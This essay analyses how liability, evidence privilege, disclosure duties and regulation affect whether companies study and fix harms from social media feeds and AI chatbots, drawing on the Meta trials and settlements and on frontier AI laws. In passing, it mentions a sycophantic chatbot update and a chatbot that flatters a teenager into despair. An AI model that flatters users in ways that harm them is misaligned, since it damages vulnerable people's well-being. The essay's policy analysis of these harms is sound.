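If a developer publishes a bad test result and plaintiffs' lawyers quote it to a jury, the next developer may decide not to test. Economists have studied this problem since at least the early 1990s. Whether liability encourages or discourages testing depends mostly on what a plaintiff has to prove about the company's knowledge.

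### A study that costs 5

Suppose a feature has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, it does $100 million of damage. Fixing it costs $30 million, and a study that reveals whether it is harmful costs $5 million.

A company that studies the feature and fixes it when needed spends 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 on average. Without a study or a fix, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Fixing the feature without studying it costs 30. The study is therefore worth doing, but the company will pay for it only if the law makes it bear enough of the harm.

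| Company is liable | Cost of not looking | Cost of studying, and fixing if needed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all harm (strict liability) | 20 | 11 | Study |
| Only if it actually knew | 0 | 11 | Don't study |
| If it should have known | 20 × *q* | 11 | Study if *q* is above 55% |

Here *q* is the chance that a court would hold the company liable for the harm even if the company had never studied it. The 55% is 11 divided by 20. Most of the 11 is the expected cost of the fix, so cheaper research doesn't solve the problem. Even a free study would be worth running only if *q* were above 30%.

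*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) shows in general that, under strict liability, a company that will pay for all the harm has the right incentive to learn about it. But companies rarely pay for all of it. If injured users recover only a share of their losses, a strictly liable company studies the feature when that share is above 55%. Once it knows about the harm, it will pay for the fix when the share is above 30%. Between 30% and 55%, the company would fix a harm it knew about but won't pay for the study that would find it.

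In a 1997 article on toxic products, law professor Wendy Wagner described how liability can reward manufacturers for not studying harms. Someone with cancer has to prove that a particular chemical caused it, and usually can't if nobody has tested the chemical. The manufacturer therefore benefits from the lack of research, even under strict liability. Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer had skipped basic testing, courts should presume causation and let the manufacturer try to disprove it. Feeds have a similar problem, since outsiders can't easily run experiments on a company's ranking formula.

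In US negligence cases, liability mostly depends on what the company should have known, and *Borel* requires a maker to test its own product, so *q* should be fairly high. But without Meta's research, K.G.M.'s lawyers would have had much less evidence that the design was dangerous.

### When knowing costs extra

Punitive damages for known harms make a company more likely to act on a study and less likely to run one. Suppose only one injured user in ten wins. A harm of 100 then costs the company 10 on average, so a company that has found the harm won't fix it if the fix costs 30. Now suppose juries add punitive damages of four times the compensation whenever the company knew of the harm. The expected cost rises to 50, and the company pays for the fix.

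The calculation is different before the study. A company that doesn't run the study expects to pay 0.2 × 10 = 2. Suppose the study is also worth 7 to the company because it helps improve the product. Without punitive damages, the net cost of running it is 5 − 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 0, which is less than 2, so the company goes ahead. With punitive damages, the company would have to pay for a fix whenever it found harm. The net cost rises to 5 − 7 + 0.2 × 30 = 4, which is more than 2, so the company cancels the study.

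In this example, punitive damages leave users no better off, because a company that would have learned of the harm and done nothing now never learns of it. Punitive damages help users only when the company already has the finding or would have run the study anyway. If juries also imposed them on companies that deliberately avoided looking, not looking would cost 0.2 × 50 = 10, and the company would study the feature and fix it. However, it is difficult to prove that a company's ignorance was deliberate.

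Jennifer Arlen identified a related problem in a 1994 article on corporate crime. A company that polices its staff deters some crimes but also uncovers others, which makes it easier to convict. If the second effect is larger, tougher penalties can lead the company to police less. A company whose feed has been running for years faces the same problem, because a study done today is also evidence for everyone hurt since launch. If users hurt in the past could recover 50 with the study and nothing without it, studying would cost the company 11 + 0.2 × 50 = 21, which is more than the 20 a strictly liable company expects to pay for future harm if it doesn't study.

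Requiring companies to publish their results can also discourage them from studying harms. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares companies that must disclose what they learn with companies that may keep quiet. Consumers benefit from disclosure of whatever a company knows, but companies learn more if they can stay silent about bad news. Suppose there is no liability and a study costs 5. It has an 80% chance of a good result, which adds 10 in sales, and a 20% chance of a bad one, which loses 40 if customers hear of it. A company that can withhold a bad result gains 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 on average by running the study. If it must publish, it loses 5 on average, so it doesn't run the study.

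Letting companies stay silent can therefore be better for society overall, but it isn't always. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), an earlier version of the paper, found that the same holds when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect, since a company that pays for the harm anyway has nothing to gain by hiding it. These findings are a reason to be careful about laws that require AI developers to publish their test results but let them decide what to test.

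### "Don't ask, don't tell"

Arturo Béjar gave the clearest courtroom description of a company choosing not to know, at the states' trial in Oakland on 19 August 2026. He said that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 on its platforms; he was not describing Meta's research in general (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

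His description fits the actual-knowledge rule very well. COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy, applies to a general-audience service only when the company actually knows it is collecting data from a child under 13. Asking can therefore create legal duties, while not asking has few drawbacks. That gives Meta a motive not to ask, although it doesn't prove the motive explains what Meta did. Meta's general defence at the trial was that it works tirelessly to keep children safe, according to *'Harvest their data and hide the truth from the public'* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026).

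### What the researchers say

The evidence that Meta discouraged research comes largely from its former researchers. Two of them testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, including Jason Sattizahn, who had studied Meta's virtual-reality products. In written answers afterwards, Sattizahn (2025) said that lawyers held up studies until researchers agreed to collect less incriminating data, ruled out analyses that might make the products look harmful, and decided who inside the company could see the results. He wrote that, with rare exceptions, the lawyers edited the results in every report he published at Meta after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, and that they threatened retaliation when he and others objected.

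Meta replied that critics had combined a few examples to tell a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety. That is a decent answer to the claim that Meta had stopped looking for harms, but it doesn't address Sattizahn's main complaint, which was about what lawyers did to the studies that went ahead.

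Other evidence supports parts of his account. In August 2026, a former researcher testifying at Tennessee's trial against Meta accused the company of unethically suppressing and interfering with research on users' experience (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). Later that month in Oakland, the states showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting critical information about teen safety before it went to Adam Mosseri. MLex (2026) reports that Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency for users.

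The 2023 chat matters because redacting a report limits what Mosseri, the head of Instagram, knows. That can weaken claims for punitive damages and securities fraud, even though the company still legally knows what the report found. It also makes a fix less likely, since Mosseri was one of the people who could order one.

### Four documents, four courts

The best documents on the subject are four sets of messages between Meta researchers, written between November 2022 and July 2023. Meta handed them over in a lawsuit brought by the District of Columbia. The District pointed out that the messages seemed to contain legal advice, and Meta demanded them back.

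Meta relied on attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential conversations about legal advice out of court. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. It covers what the client and lawyer said to each other, but not the facts they discussed, so a survey doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. Clients lose the privilege if they use the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

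In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that this crime-fraud exception applied. According to her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, two of the documents relayed advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators might use them. In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. The lawyers' advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit".

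Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability, though a footnote leaves open whether it actually did. She did not find that Meta had committed a fraud, and she also relied on a broad version of the exception that covers other misconduct incompatible with a fair trial. In January 2026 she refused to reconsider and accused Meta of trying to recharacterise the messages by "sleight of hand", according to Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*.

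That same month, two courts in California reviewed the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes the reasoning of the federal judge handling discovery in the Oakland litigation, who asked whether Meta had destroyed any evidence. The plaintiffs already had seven versions of the study in the first two documents, and a researcher had written that the language "ultimately" didn't change. The slides in the fourth document did change, but Meta still had the earlier versions. The judge kept the advice privileged and ordered Meta to produce the older drafts so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed.

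In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl held that legal advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys the research or conceals it in litigation. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes her ruling in support of Meta. It argues that lawyers routinely tell employees not to write down loose conclusions like "this is negligence", and that no advice about legal risk is safe if such advice counts as obscuring liability.

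The Chamber is right that Williams's wording is too broad. A lawyer who asks a researcher to write "associated with" instead of "causes" may be making the report more accurate. But the brief mostly discusses edits like that one, which differ from removing a finding because an investigator might read it. The District's appeals court declined to intervene on 16 July, but its decision does not establish that the judge was right. Under the standard quoted in MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion.

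Judge Gonzalez Rogers took a third approach in August, when Meta tried to stop Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which the privilege doesn't cover, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She refused a blanket ban and planned to review the communications one by one. She added that even if an instruction to change a report was privileged, the witness could still describe what the report contained before the change. She also doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

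Meta responded to Williams that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The federal ruling supports this for the documents that the judge examined. But a company can avoid an awkward finding without deleting anything if it redesigns a study so that the data is never collected, and comparing drafts can't recover that data.

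### Was it the lawsuits?

Litigation almost certainly affected a few of Meta's studies. The researchers in the third document wrote at the time that lawyers wanted to block or redesign work because of it. This is good evidence that lawsuits changed the content of some research at Meta, but it is much harder to show that they reduced the amount.

The order of events makes it hard to tell whether liability led Meta to avoid research. Meta dropped Project Mercury before the 2021 leak and before the federal cases were consolidated in Oakland in 2022. In 2021, after The Wall Street Journal reported on Instagram's research, Zuckerberg suggested in an email to Sheryl Sandberg and Nick Clegg that Meta should do less of it, noting that Apple doesn't seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. The email followed bad press about a leak rather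 than a verdict. It was only a suggestion, though Zuckerberg had the authority to make the decision.

Meta's witness, a senior data analyst, told the Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research because the leak had shown him that people would misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). According to a CNBC report quoted on Currier's blog, Meta clamped down on its research teams after Haugen went public.

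The effects of leaks and lawsuits are hard to separate, though. The leak helped start the litigation, and a leaked survey is expensive partly because a plaintiff can use it. Sattizahn says lawyers did the editing after the leak, which suggests that legal risk was at least the means by which fear of another leak changed the research.

Cost is a third explanation. TechRepublic's *Layoffs and Lawsuits Collide in Meta's Worst Week Yet* reports that Meta laid off about 700 people, some of them in its virtual-reality division, hours before the Los Angeles verdict, so the verdict can't have caused those cuts. Meta was also apparently retreating from virtual reality as a business, according to Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026). A company that is losing interest in a product will study it less, whatever the courts do.

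There is little evidence about what companies have done since the verdicts. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, an unsigned summary, mentions firms that have cut their safety research teams, but this is weak evidence of a trend. Riley's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* reports that companies have been reassessing the safety of their products, which is difficult to do without research. CNBC noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in researchers who study the effects of their models. That investment came after Meta's clampdown but mostly before the verdicts, so it doesn't show how the verdicts affected them.

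Settling the question would require comparing the number of user-harm studies started each year at several companies that faced lawsuits with the number at similar companies that didn't. None of the trials produced these counts. Meta's figure of 180 covers one division and has no earlier period to compare it with.

Other companies can see the size of Meta's recent penalties, which Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, puts at $42 billion. More than half of that seems to be the New Mexico privacy penalty, which had little to do with research on teenagers. An executive at another company deciding whether to approve a survey can't tell how much smaller the total would have been if Meta had never run one, and may well assume it would have been much smaller.

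### Keeping the study or the fix from the jury

Courts could reduce the legal risk of doing research for companies by refusing to let plaintiffs see it. In 1970 a federal judge in Washington let a hospital withhold the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed patients' care. He thought doctors wouldn't criticise each other frankly if the minutes could turn up in a lawsuit. Companies have since tried to extend this privilege for self-critical analysis to their own safety reviews, but most courts have refused.

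The Ninth Circuit rejected one such attempt in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The court reasoned that companies have other reasons to review safety, such as avoiding lawsuits. In terms of the model, this assumes that a company that doesn't look for harms will still pay for most of them. That may be true of accidents on a ship, where an injured sailor knows what injured him, but it is less convincing for a feed, because most users will never learn whether it contributed to their illness.

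But the privilege would have a serious drawback where liability depends on actual knowledge. A company could learn of a harm from a privileged study, leave it in place, and rely on nobody being able to prove that it knew. The privilege would weaken its reason to act on what it found as well as its reason to avoid looking.

Evidence law does more to protect fixes. If a company repairs something after an accident, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops the injured person from using the repair to prove that the company was negligent or that the product was defective or needed a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a fix for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. The injured person can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held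 in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products.

Someone who became ill while using Instagram in 2020 therefore generally can't argue in federal court that Meta admitted a defect by introducing Teen Accounts in 2024. But the rule only covers fixes made after the injury. A girl who became ill in 2023 could point to the option to hide like counts, which Meta had released two years earlier, and ask why it wasn't the default.

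Federal courts have also mostly held that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it. A company can therefore usually keep evidence of the repair from the jury, but not the study that prompted it. A company that only suspects a feature is harmful could change it without studying it, which would leave no damaging report. In the model, this costs 30, compared with 11 for studying the feature first, and the feature is harmless four times out of five.

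## What rules make a finding change the system?

A court can order a company to change a harmful system as well as pay for the harm. New Mexico sought both from Meta, and asked Judge Biedscheid to order changes to the company's recommendation algorithms and a child safety monitor to oversee them. In August 2026 he refused to order the changes or the monitor, although he had just found that the platforms' pursuit of engagement was making teenagers ill.

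### What New Mexico asked for and got

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found the algorithm requests vague, aspirational, and too intrusive for Meta's business. The judge also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because they would change how Meta displays other people's posts. He had a related objection to the monitor. Unlike a factory monitor, who measures smoke against a known limit, this one would have had to choose which harms to measure, set the limits, and perhaps tell Meta to offer a different product.

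He had a point about vagueness. The state's expert had suggested, among other changes, giving more weight to safety. In the two-post example, a penalty weight of 3 gives safety more weight, but the user still sees post A. Meta could have obeyed such an order without changing anybody's feed.

A court can also set a result and leave the formula to the company. It could order Meta to cut the share of teenagers who lose sleep because of Instagram from 7.4%, Meta's own estimate, to below 5% within a year, by whatever means it chooses. The target doesn't depend on what any post says, so it should be easier to defend under Section 230, and a monitor could measure progress toward it. Someone would still have to justify choosing 5% over 4% or 6%. In pollution cases, a regulator has often already justified a limit.

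Biedscheid also left autoplay and infinite scroll alone. He agreed that they contribute to compulsive use, but they affect how users see posts, and Meta's competitors use them too. An order against Meta alone might have sent teenagers to TikTok, so he thought lawmakers should deal with them. He was readier to restrict features with little connection to content. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

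- stop most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and during school hours in term time
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them
- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram
- never recommend their accounts to adults they aren't connected to
- stop those adults from messaging them

The orders last five years, and Meta must report on its compliance twice a year.

A limit of 90 hours a month is about three hours a day. The heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, or 145 hours a month, so the limit would cut their use by more than a third. A girl who scrolls only from midnight to 1:30 every night would use 45 hours a month and never reach the limit.

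The ban on recommending teenagers' accounts to strangers constrains an algorithm, even though the judge said he was granting no relief of that kind. It allows no such recommendations, so anyone with the data can check whether Meta has complied. It also directly addresses what Meta's tests had found about groomers, but it depends on Meta knowing which users are teenagers.

One of the other orders shows how a measurable target can be flawed. After five years, Meta's rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse must be at least 5% better than a baseline that Meta reports itself. The order doesn't define the rate. To calculate the share of images it catches, Meta would need to know how many it misses. A lower reported baseline would also make the target easier to meet.

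### The states' agreement with Meta

The consent judgment that ended the states' trial the same month includes terms that Biedscheid wouldn't order. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), a judge deciding whether to approve a consent judgment asks whether it is fair, reasonable, lawful and within the general scope of the case. Since 1986 the Supreme Court has accepted that such a judgment can go beyond what a court could have ordered after a trial, so nobody had to decide whether the First Amendment would have stopped a judge from imposing these terms on Meta.

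*Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describe the settlement's main terms. The table compares those terms with New Mexico's.

| | New Mexico's order | States' consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for teenagers | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day |
| Night | No notifications, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | No access by default, midnight to 6 a.m. |
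| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default |
| Choice of posts | Unchanged | Optional non-personalised feed |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Outside check | None, though the court may appoint a monitor later | Independent auditor |

Most of these limits are outside the ranking objective. The Center for Digital Democracy argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, and that designing to hold their attention is how the business is meant to work. Calvert (2026) responds in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups, which is true but doesn't make the ranking objective any less important.

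Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on a feed where the system fills every slot with either post A or post B. It always picks A, so she sees 45 four-minute posts and has nine bad experiences a day. A two-hour limit would reduce that to six. If the system always picked B, she could stay for three hours, see 60 three-minute posts, and have about one bad experience. The limit works much better against harm that comes from the hours themselves, such as lost sleep.

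The non-personalised feed, which shows posts in chronological order, removes the engagement objective for anyone who chooses it. Few people will choose it, if Instagram's other optional settings are a guide. Meta also has a reason not to promote it. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, and those users spent much less time on the apps. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so a chronological feed has risks too.

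### Are written reasons enough?

Clauses II.E.3 and II.F.3 of the judgment require Meta to do internal research and to adjust its policies where they miss harm. Clause II.B.5 presumes that Meta has complied if it assesses the matter, documents the assessment, and either makes a change or explains why it didn't.

Requiring a company to write down the reasons for its decision is an improvement on what happened to some of Meta's earlier research. Zuckerberg, for example, didn't answer Béjar's message. Under this requirement, a company has to respond, and the document will show who decided and what they knew.

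Meta still wouldn't have to change the feed. It could study post A, confirm the 20% figure, and write that the survey relied on users' own reports and that switching to post B would cut viewing time by a quarter. Both statements would be true, and Meta could leave λ at zero. A presumption is normally open to challenge, so the states could argue that the reasons were a pretence. But that would be hard to prove, because the evidence in this field is nearly always uncertain enough to support a respectable reason for waiting.

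Britain has tried something similar with its corporate governance code, which lets listed companies either follow a rule or explain why they don't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied large British companies and found that many of those departing from the code gave either a standard explanation that told shareholders very little or no explanation at all. Requiring reasons has worked better in US transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but can't order anyone to follow them. The Department of Transportation must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. Recipients have adopted most of the board's recommendations. But the board is independent, it publishes both its recommendations and its view of the replies, and there is less doubt about whether a plane crash hurt anyone than about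 whether an automated system did.

How well clause II.B.5 works will therefore depend a lot on who reads the reasons. An independent auditor has access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. In *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others see the auditor as a key part of the settlement, though nobody thinks the arrangement is perfect.

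The settlement leaves two gaps. The public will get only summaries, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents therefore can't judge the data for themselves. The auditor also can't see privileged material. If lawyers help choose a study's questions, or write the first draft of the reasons for rejecting a fix, Meta can claim that the most revealing documents are privileged. Courts in Washington and California have already disagreed about four sets of such messages. The settlement would be stronger if it required Meta to keep the assessment and the reasons in documents that no lawyer had edited.

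Béjar wants "effectiveness obligations", which are duties to achieve a reduction in harm, as measured by someone other than Meta. The settlement has no general duty of this kind, but it does set up a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. The foundation could do some of the measuring if Meta lets it run experiments on the feed. If it can only survey teenagers, it will have the same trouble as everyone else outside the company in separating cause from correlation.

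### Paying more if rivals join

About $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed. Meta owes roughly another $5 billion only if its rivals accept similar limits and payments. Rivals can meet this condition by settling, by coming under a law with equivalent duties, or by complying voluntarily and having their compliance verified. Meta's night block and daily limit would then become stricter. Scientific American reports that the condition includes a one-hour daily limit at YouTube and TikTok.

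Meta (2026) publicly urged both companies to join, even though that would cost it billions. Otherwise, a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and then Meta loses the advertising while her sleep doesn't improve. The condition deals with the problem that had worried Biedscheid, and it does so without a new law. But it can also fail, because the industry may no longer count as having adopted the limits if a new app gets at least 5 million teenage users who spend half an hour a day on it for four months in a row.

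The payments may cost Meta less than their size suggests. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the states must identify at least half of the money as restitution and remediation for tax purposes. Unlike fines, such payments are generally deductible for US companies. At a 21% tax rate, deducting half of $12 billion would save Meta about $1.3 billion.

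### Europe makes the company look

US plaintiffs usually have to wait for an injury or a false statement, but the EU's Digital Services Act applies earlier. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems, and platforms must carry it out every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include changing the algorithm.

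The Act also has a change-or-explain rule. An independent auditor checks each platform every year, and the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing them and say what it will do instead. It must later publish the risk assessment and the audit, though it can remove confidential information. The important difference from Meta's US settlement is that the Act requires measures to be "effective", so a European regulator can accept that a company has assessed, documented and explained everything and still find that its measures don't work.

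On 10 July 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta hadn't adequately assessed the risks of its addictive design, and that its existing safeguards had failed to deal with them. The features Meta hadn't considered included personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). A company that assesses its own risks can leave out awkward questions, and the Commission treats that omission as a breach in itself. It had made a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February, as Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026) notes.

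The Commission also wants design changes of a kind Biedscheid wouldn't order. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which calls the legal basis contestable, the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". That last phrase is about as vague as anything New Mexico asked for, and a λ of 3 might satisfy it. But under the Act, Meta can propose a change and the Commission can reject it as ineffective, repeatedly if necessary, so a judge doesn't have to supply the missing detail in a single order.

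The Commission opened its investigation in May 2024 and took over two years to reach a preliminary view. Meta could still present its defence before any final decision or fine (PPC Land, *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach*, 2026). Meta says the findings ignore significant steps it has taken to protect teenagers (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *European Commission issues preliminary finding*, 2026). The maximum fine is 6% of annual turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue, which is roughly what it guaranteed the US states.

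### Cars, dehumidifiers and drugs

Makers of physical products have had to report dangers to US regulators for decades, and their record shows where such duties tend to fail.

A carmaker that determines that a vehicle has a safety defect must tell the federal regulator within five working days, then notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. It cannot opt out by explaining its reasons. The rule's weak point is that these duties depend on the company's own determination. Engineers at General Motors dealt for about a decade with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Early on, they classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue. In a 2008 training presentation, GM told staff to avoid the word "defect" and write "does not perform to design". GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation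 fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The rule for ordinary consumer products depends less on what the company calls the problem. A manufacturer must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If it isn't sure, it normally gets ten working days to investigate. It can report a hazard while denying that a defect exists. The regulator also assumes that such information reaches the chief executive or whoever handles reports within five days of reaching an employee who can understand it. A researcher who tells nobody is therefore largely not a problem for the rule, because the time starts running when she has the information. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire.

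Drug companies must report possible harms even earlier, before establishing the cause. If a patient on an approved drug has a serious and unexpected reaction, the company has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. The regulator can then look for patterns across thousands of reports. However, many reactions never reach the company. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

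None of these duties covers a feed. If lawmakers wrote a duty for feeds, the consumer product rule would be the best model for Meta's surveys, since a survey shows a pattern and doesn't identify injured people. The drug rule seems a better fit for chatbots. A conversation in which the system repeatedly flags a teenager's suicidal messages is a lot like a serious adverse event, and the developer could report it without first determining whether the chatbot made things worse. The report would have to avoid exposing the teenager's private messages, which is harder than removing a patient's name from a form.

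### The frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. Under California's law, the framework must cover how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to release a model, and the developer can be penalized for not following it.

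The laws also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens its limit to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws tie findings to release decisions more directly than most of the rules for feeds do, but they let the developer set the threshold. Courts therefore don't have to invent a standard, but developers have a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to delay any model that fails a strict test can break the law by releasing one, while a developer that commits only to "consider" the result probably can't. Fines reach $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York. That is 0.2%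 of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the laws' main duties begin.

These laws are also about catastrophes. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that flatters a teenager into despair isn't covered, even if it does the same to others in separate incidents. California's companion chatbot law, also in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering this kind of harm. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It also lets injured users sue. But the number of referrals doesn't show whether they worked. ChatGPT reportedly pointed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times before he died by suicide.

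### Rewarding a fix

One proposal is a safe harbour: a company that finds a harm, reports it and fixes it by a deadline would face lower penalties, or no punitive damages. In the earlier example, when past users could recover $50 million, studying the feature cost the company $21 million and not studying it cost $20 million. If fixing the harm promptly halved what past users could recover, the cost of studying would fall to 11 + 0.2 × 25 = $16 million, and the company would run the study. If the feature was harmful, past users would then get $25 million, rather than the nothing they get when the company doesn't study it.

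The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers the violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rules. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported themselves and promised to police their operations went on to comply better, though the facilities that volunteered may already have been trying to comply. In a 2010 study, they found that companies were more likely to keep such promises when regulators watched them closely.

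A company that runs a ranked feed could claim a safe harbour by making a change that does nothing. A factory's fix can be judged by whether the illegal discharge has stopped, but a ranking penalty can look like a fix even when it is too weak to reduce the harm. The protection should therefore depend on a test showing that fewer users had bad experiences after the change. A company might also disclose only the findings that were about to leak, which is a reason to count the disclosure deadline from the date of the finding.

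### A record for every finding

Lawmakers could require companies to keep a register listing each harm finding, who received it, what fixes they considered, what they decided and what happened next. Assembling that information for a handful of Meta's studies took years of litigation. Companies would have a reason to make a decision about each finding, because a blank entry would look bad. But a register would also make actual knowledge much easier to prove, which could lead companies to do fewer studies unless the law also required a minimum amount of research.

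Companies could easily game such a register. GM's staff could write "condition" for "problem", and a research team could avoid making an entry by calling a finding of harm an "insight". Managers can fill in the reasons with a standard sentence, as many British companies did. A better form would require managers to state what evidence would change their decision and when somebody will check for it. In most registers, "We doubt the survey" is a complete answer. If managers also had to commit to running an experiment by June, an auditor could check in July whether they had done it.

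### Checks before launch

A third idea is to block a change to a system until someone has tested it for the harms that earlier research found. OpenAI promised something like this after its sycophantic update. Such a rule rewards a company for turning a report into a test, and the test comes when the change is easiest to drop, before users and revenue depend on the feature.

The best evidence for checking early comes from TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case in April 2024, arguing that TikTok should have assessed the risks before launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and by August had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. An investigation into Meta's long-established features began a few weeks after the TikTok case and had produced only preliminary findings two years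 later. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a points scheme is easier to give up than a feed, but the difficulty of removing established features is also the argument for checking early.

A company can pass a check by testing too few people. Suppose a change worsens well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, around the most that ranking experiments usually find. With 1,000 people in each group, a standard test would miss that harm about 80% of the time. The company would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The rule should set how many people the company must test, or require it to show that any harm is probably below a stated limit.

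Small permitted losses also add up. If 100 consecutive ranking changes each worsened the safety metric by the full 0.24% that Meta allows for teenagers, every change would pass, but the metric would end up 27% worse. Keeping an old version of the feed running for a small group of users, and comparing it with the current version once a year, would catch the drift.

### Bonuses for safety

Companies could also link managers' pay to safety metrics. The head of a ranking team who earns a bonus based on time spent has a personal reason to leave λ at zero, and a bonus for fewer bad experiences would give them a reason to raise it. The record of safety bonuses is discouraging, however. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven people. The company still paid executives part of their safety bonuses for that year and called the year its best ever for safety, because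 its formula counted the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet.

In early 2019, Facebook announced that employees' bonuses would depend partly on progress on major social issues, but the following year it shelved a plan to hide like counts. The goal was probably too broad to give anyone a reason to accept the loss of advertising revenue.

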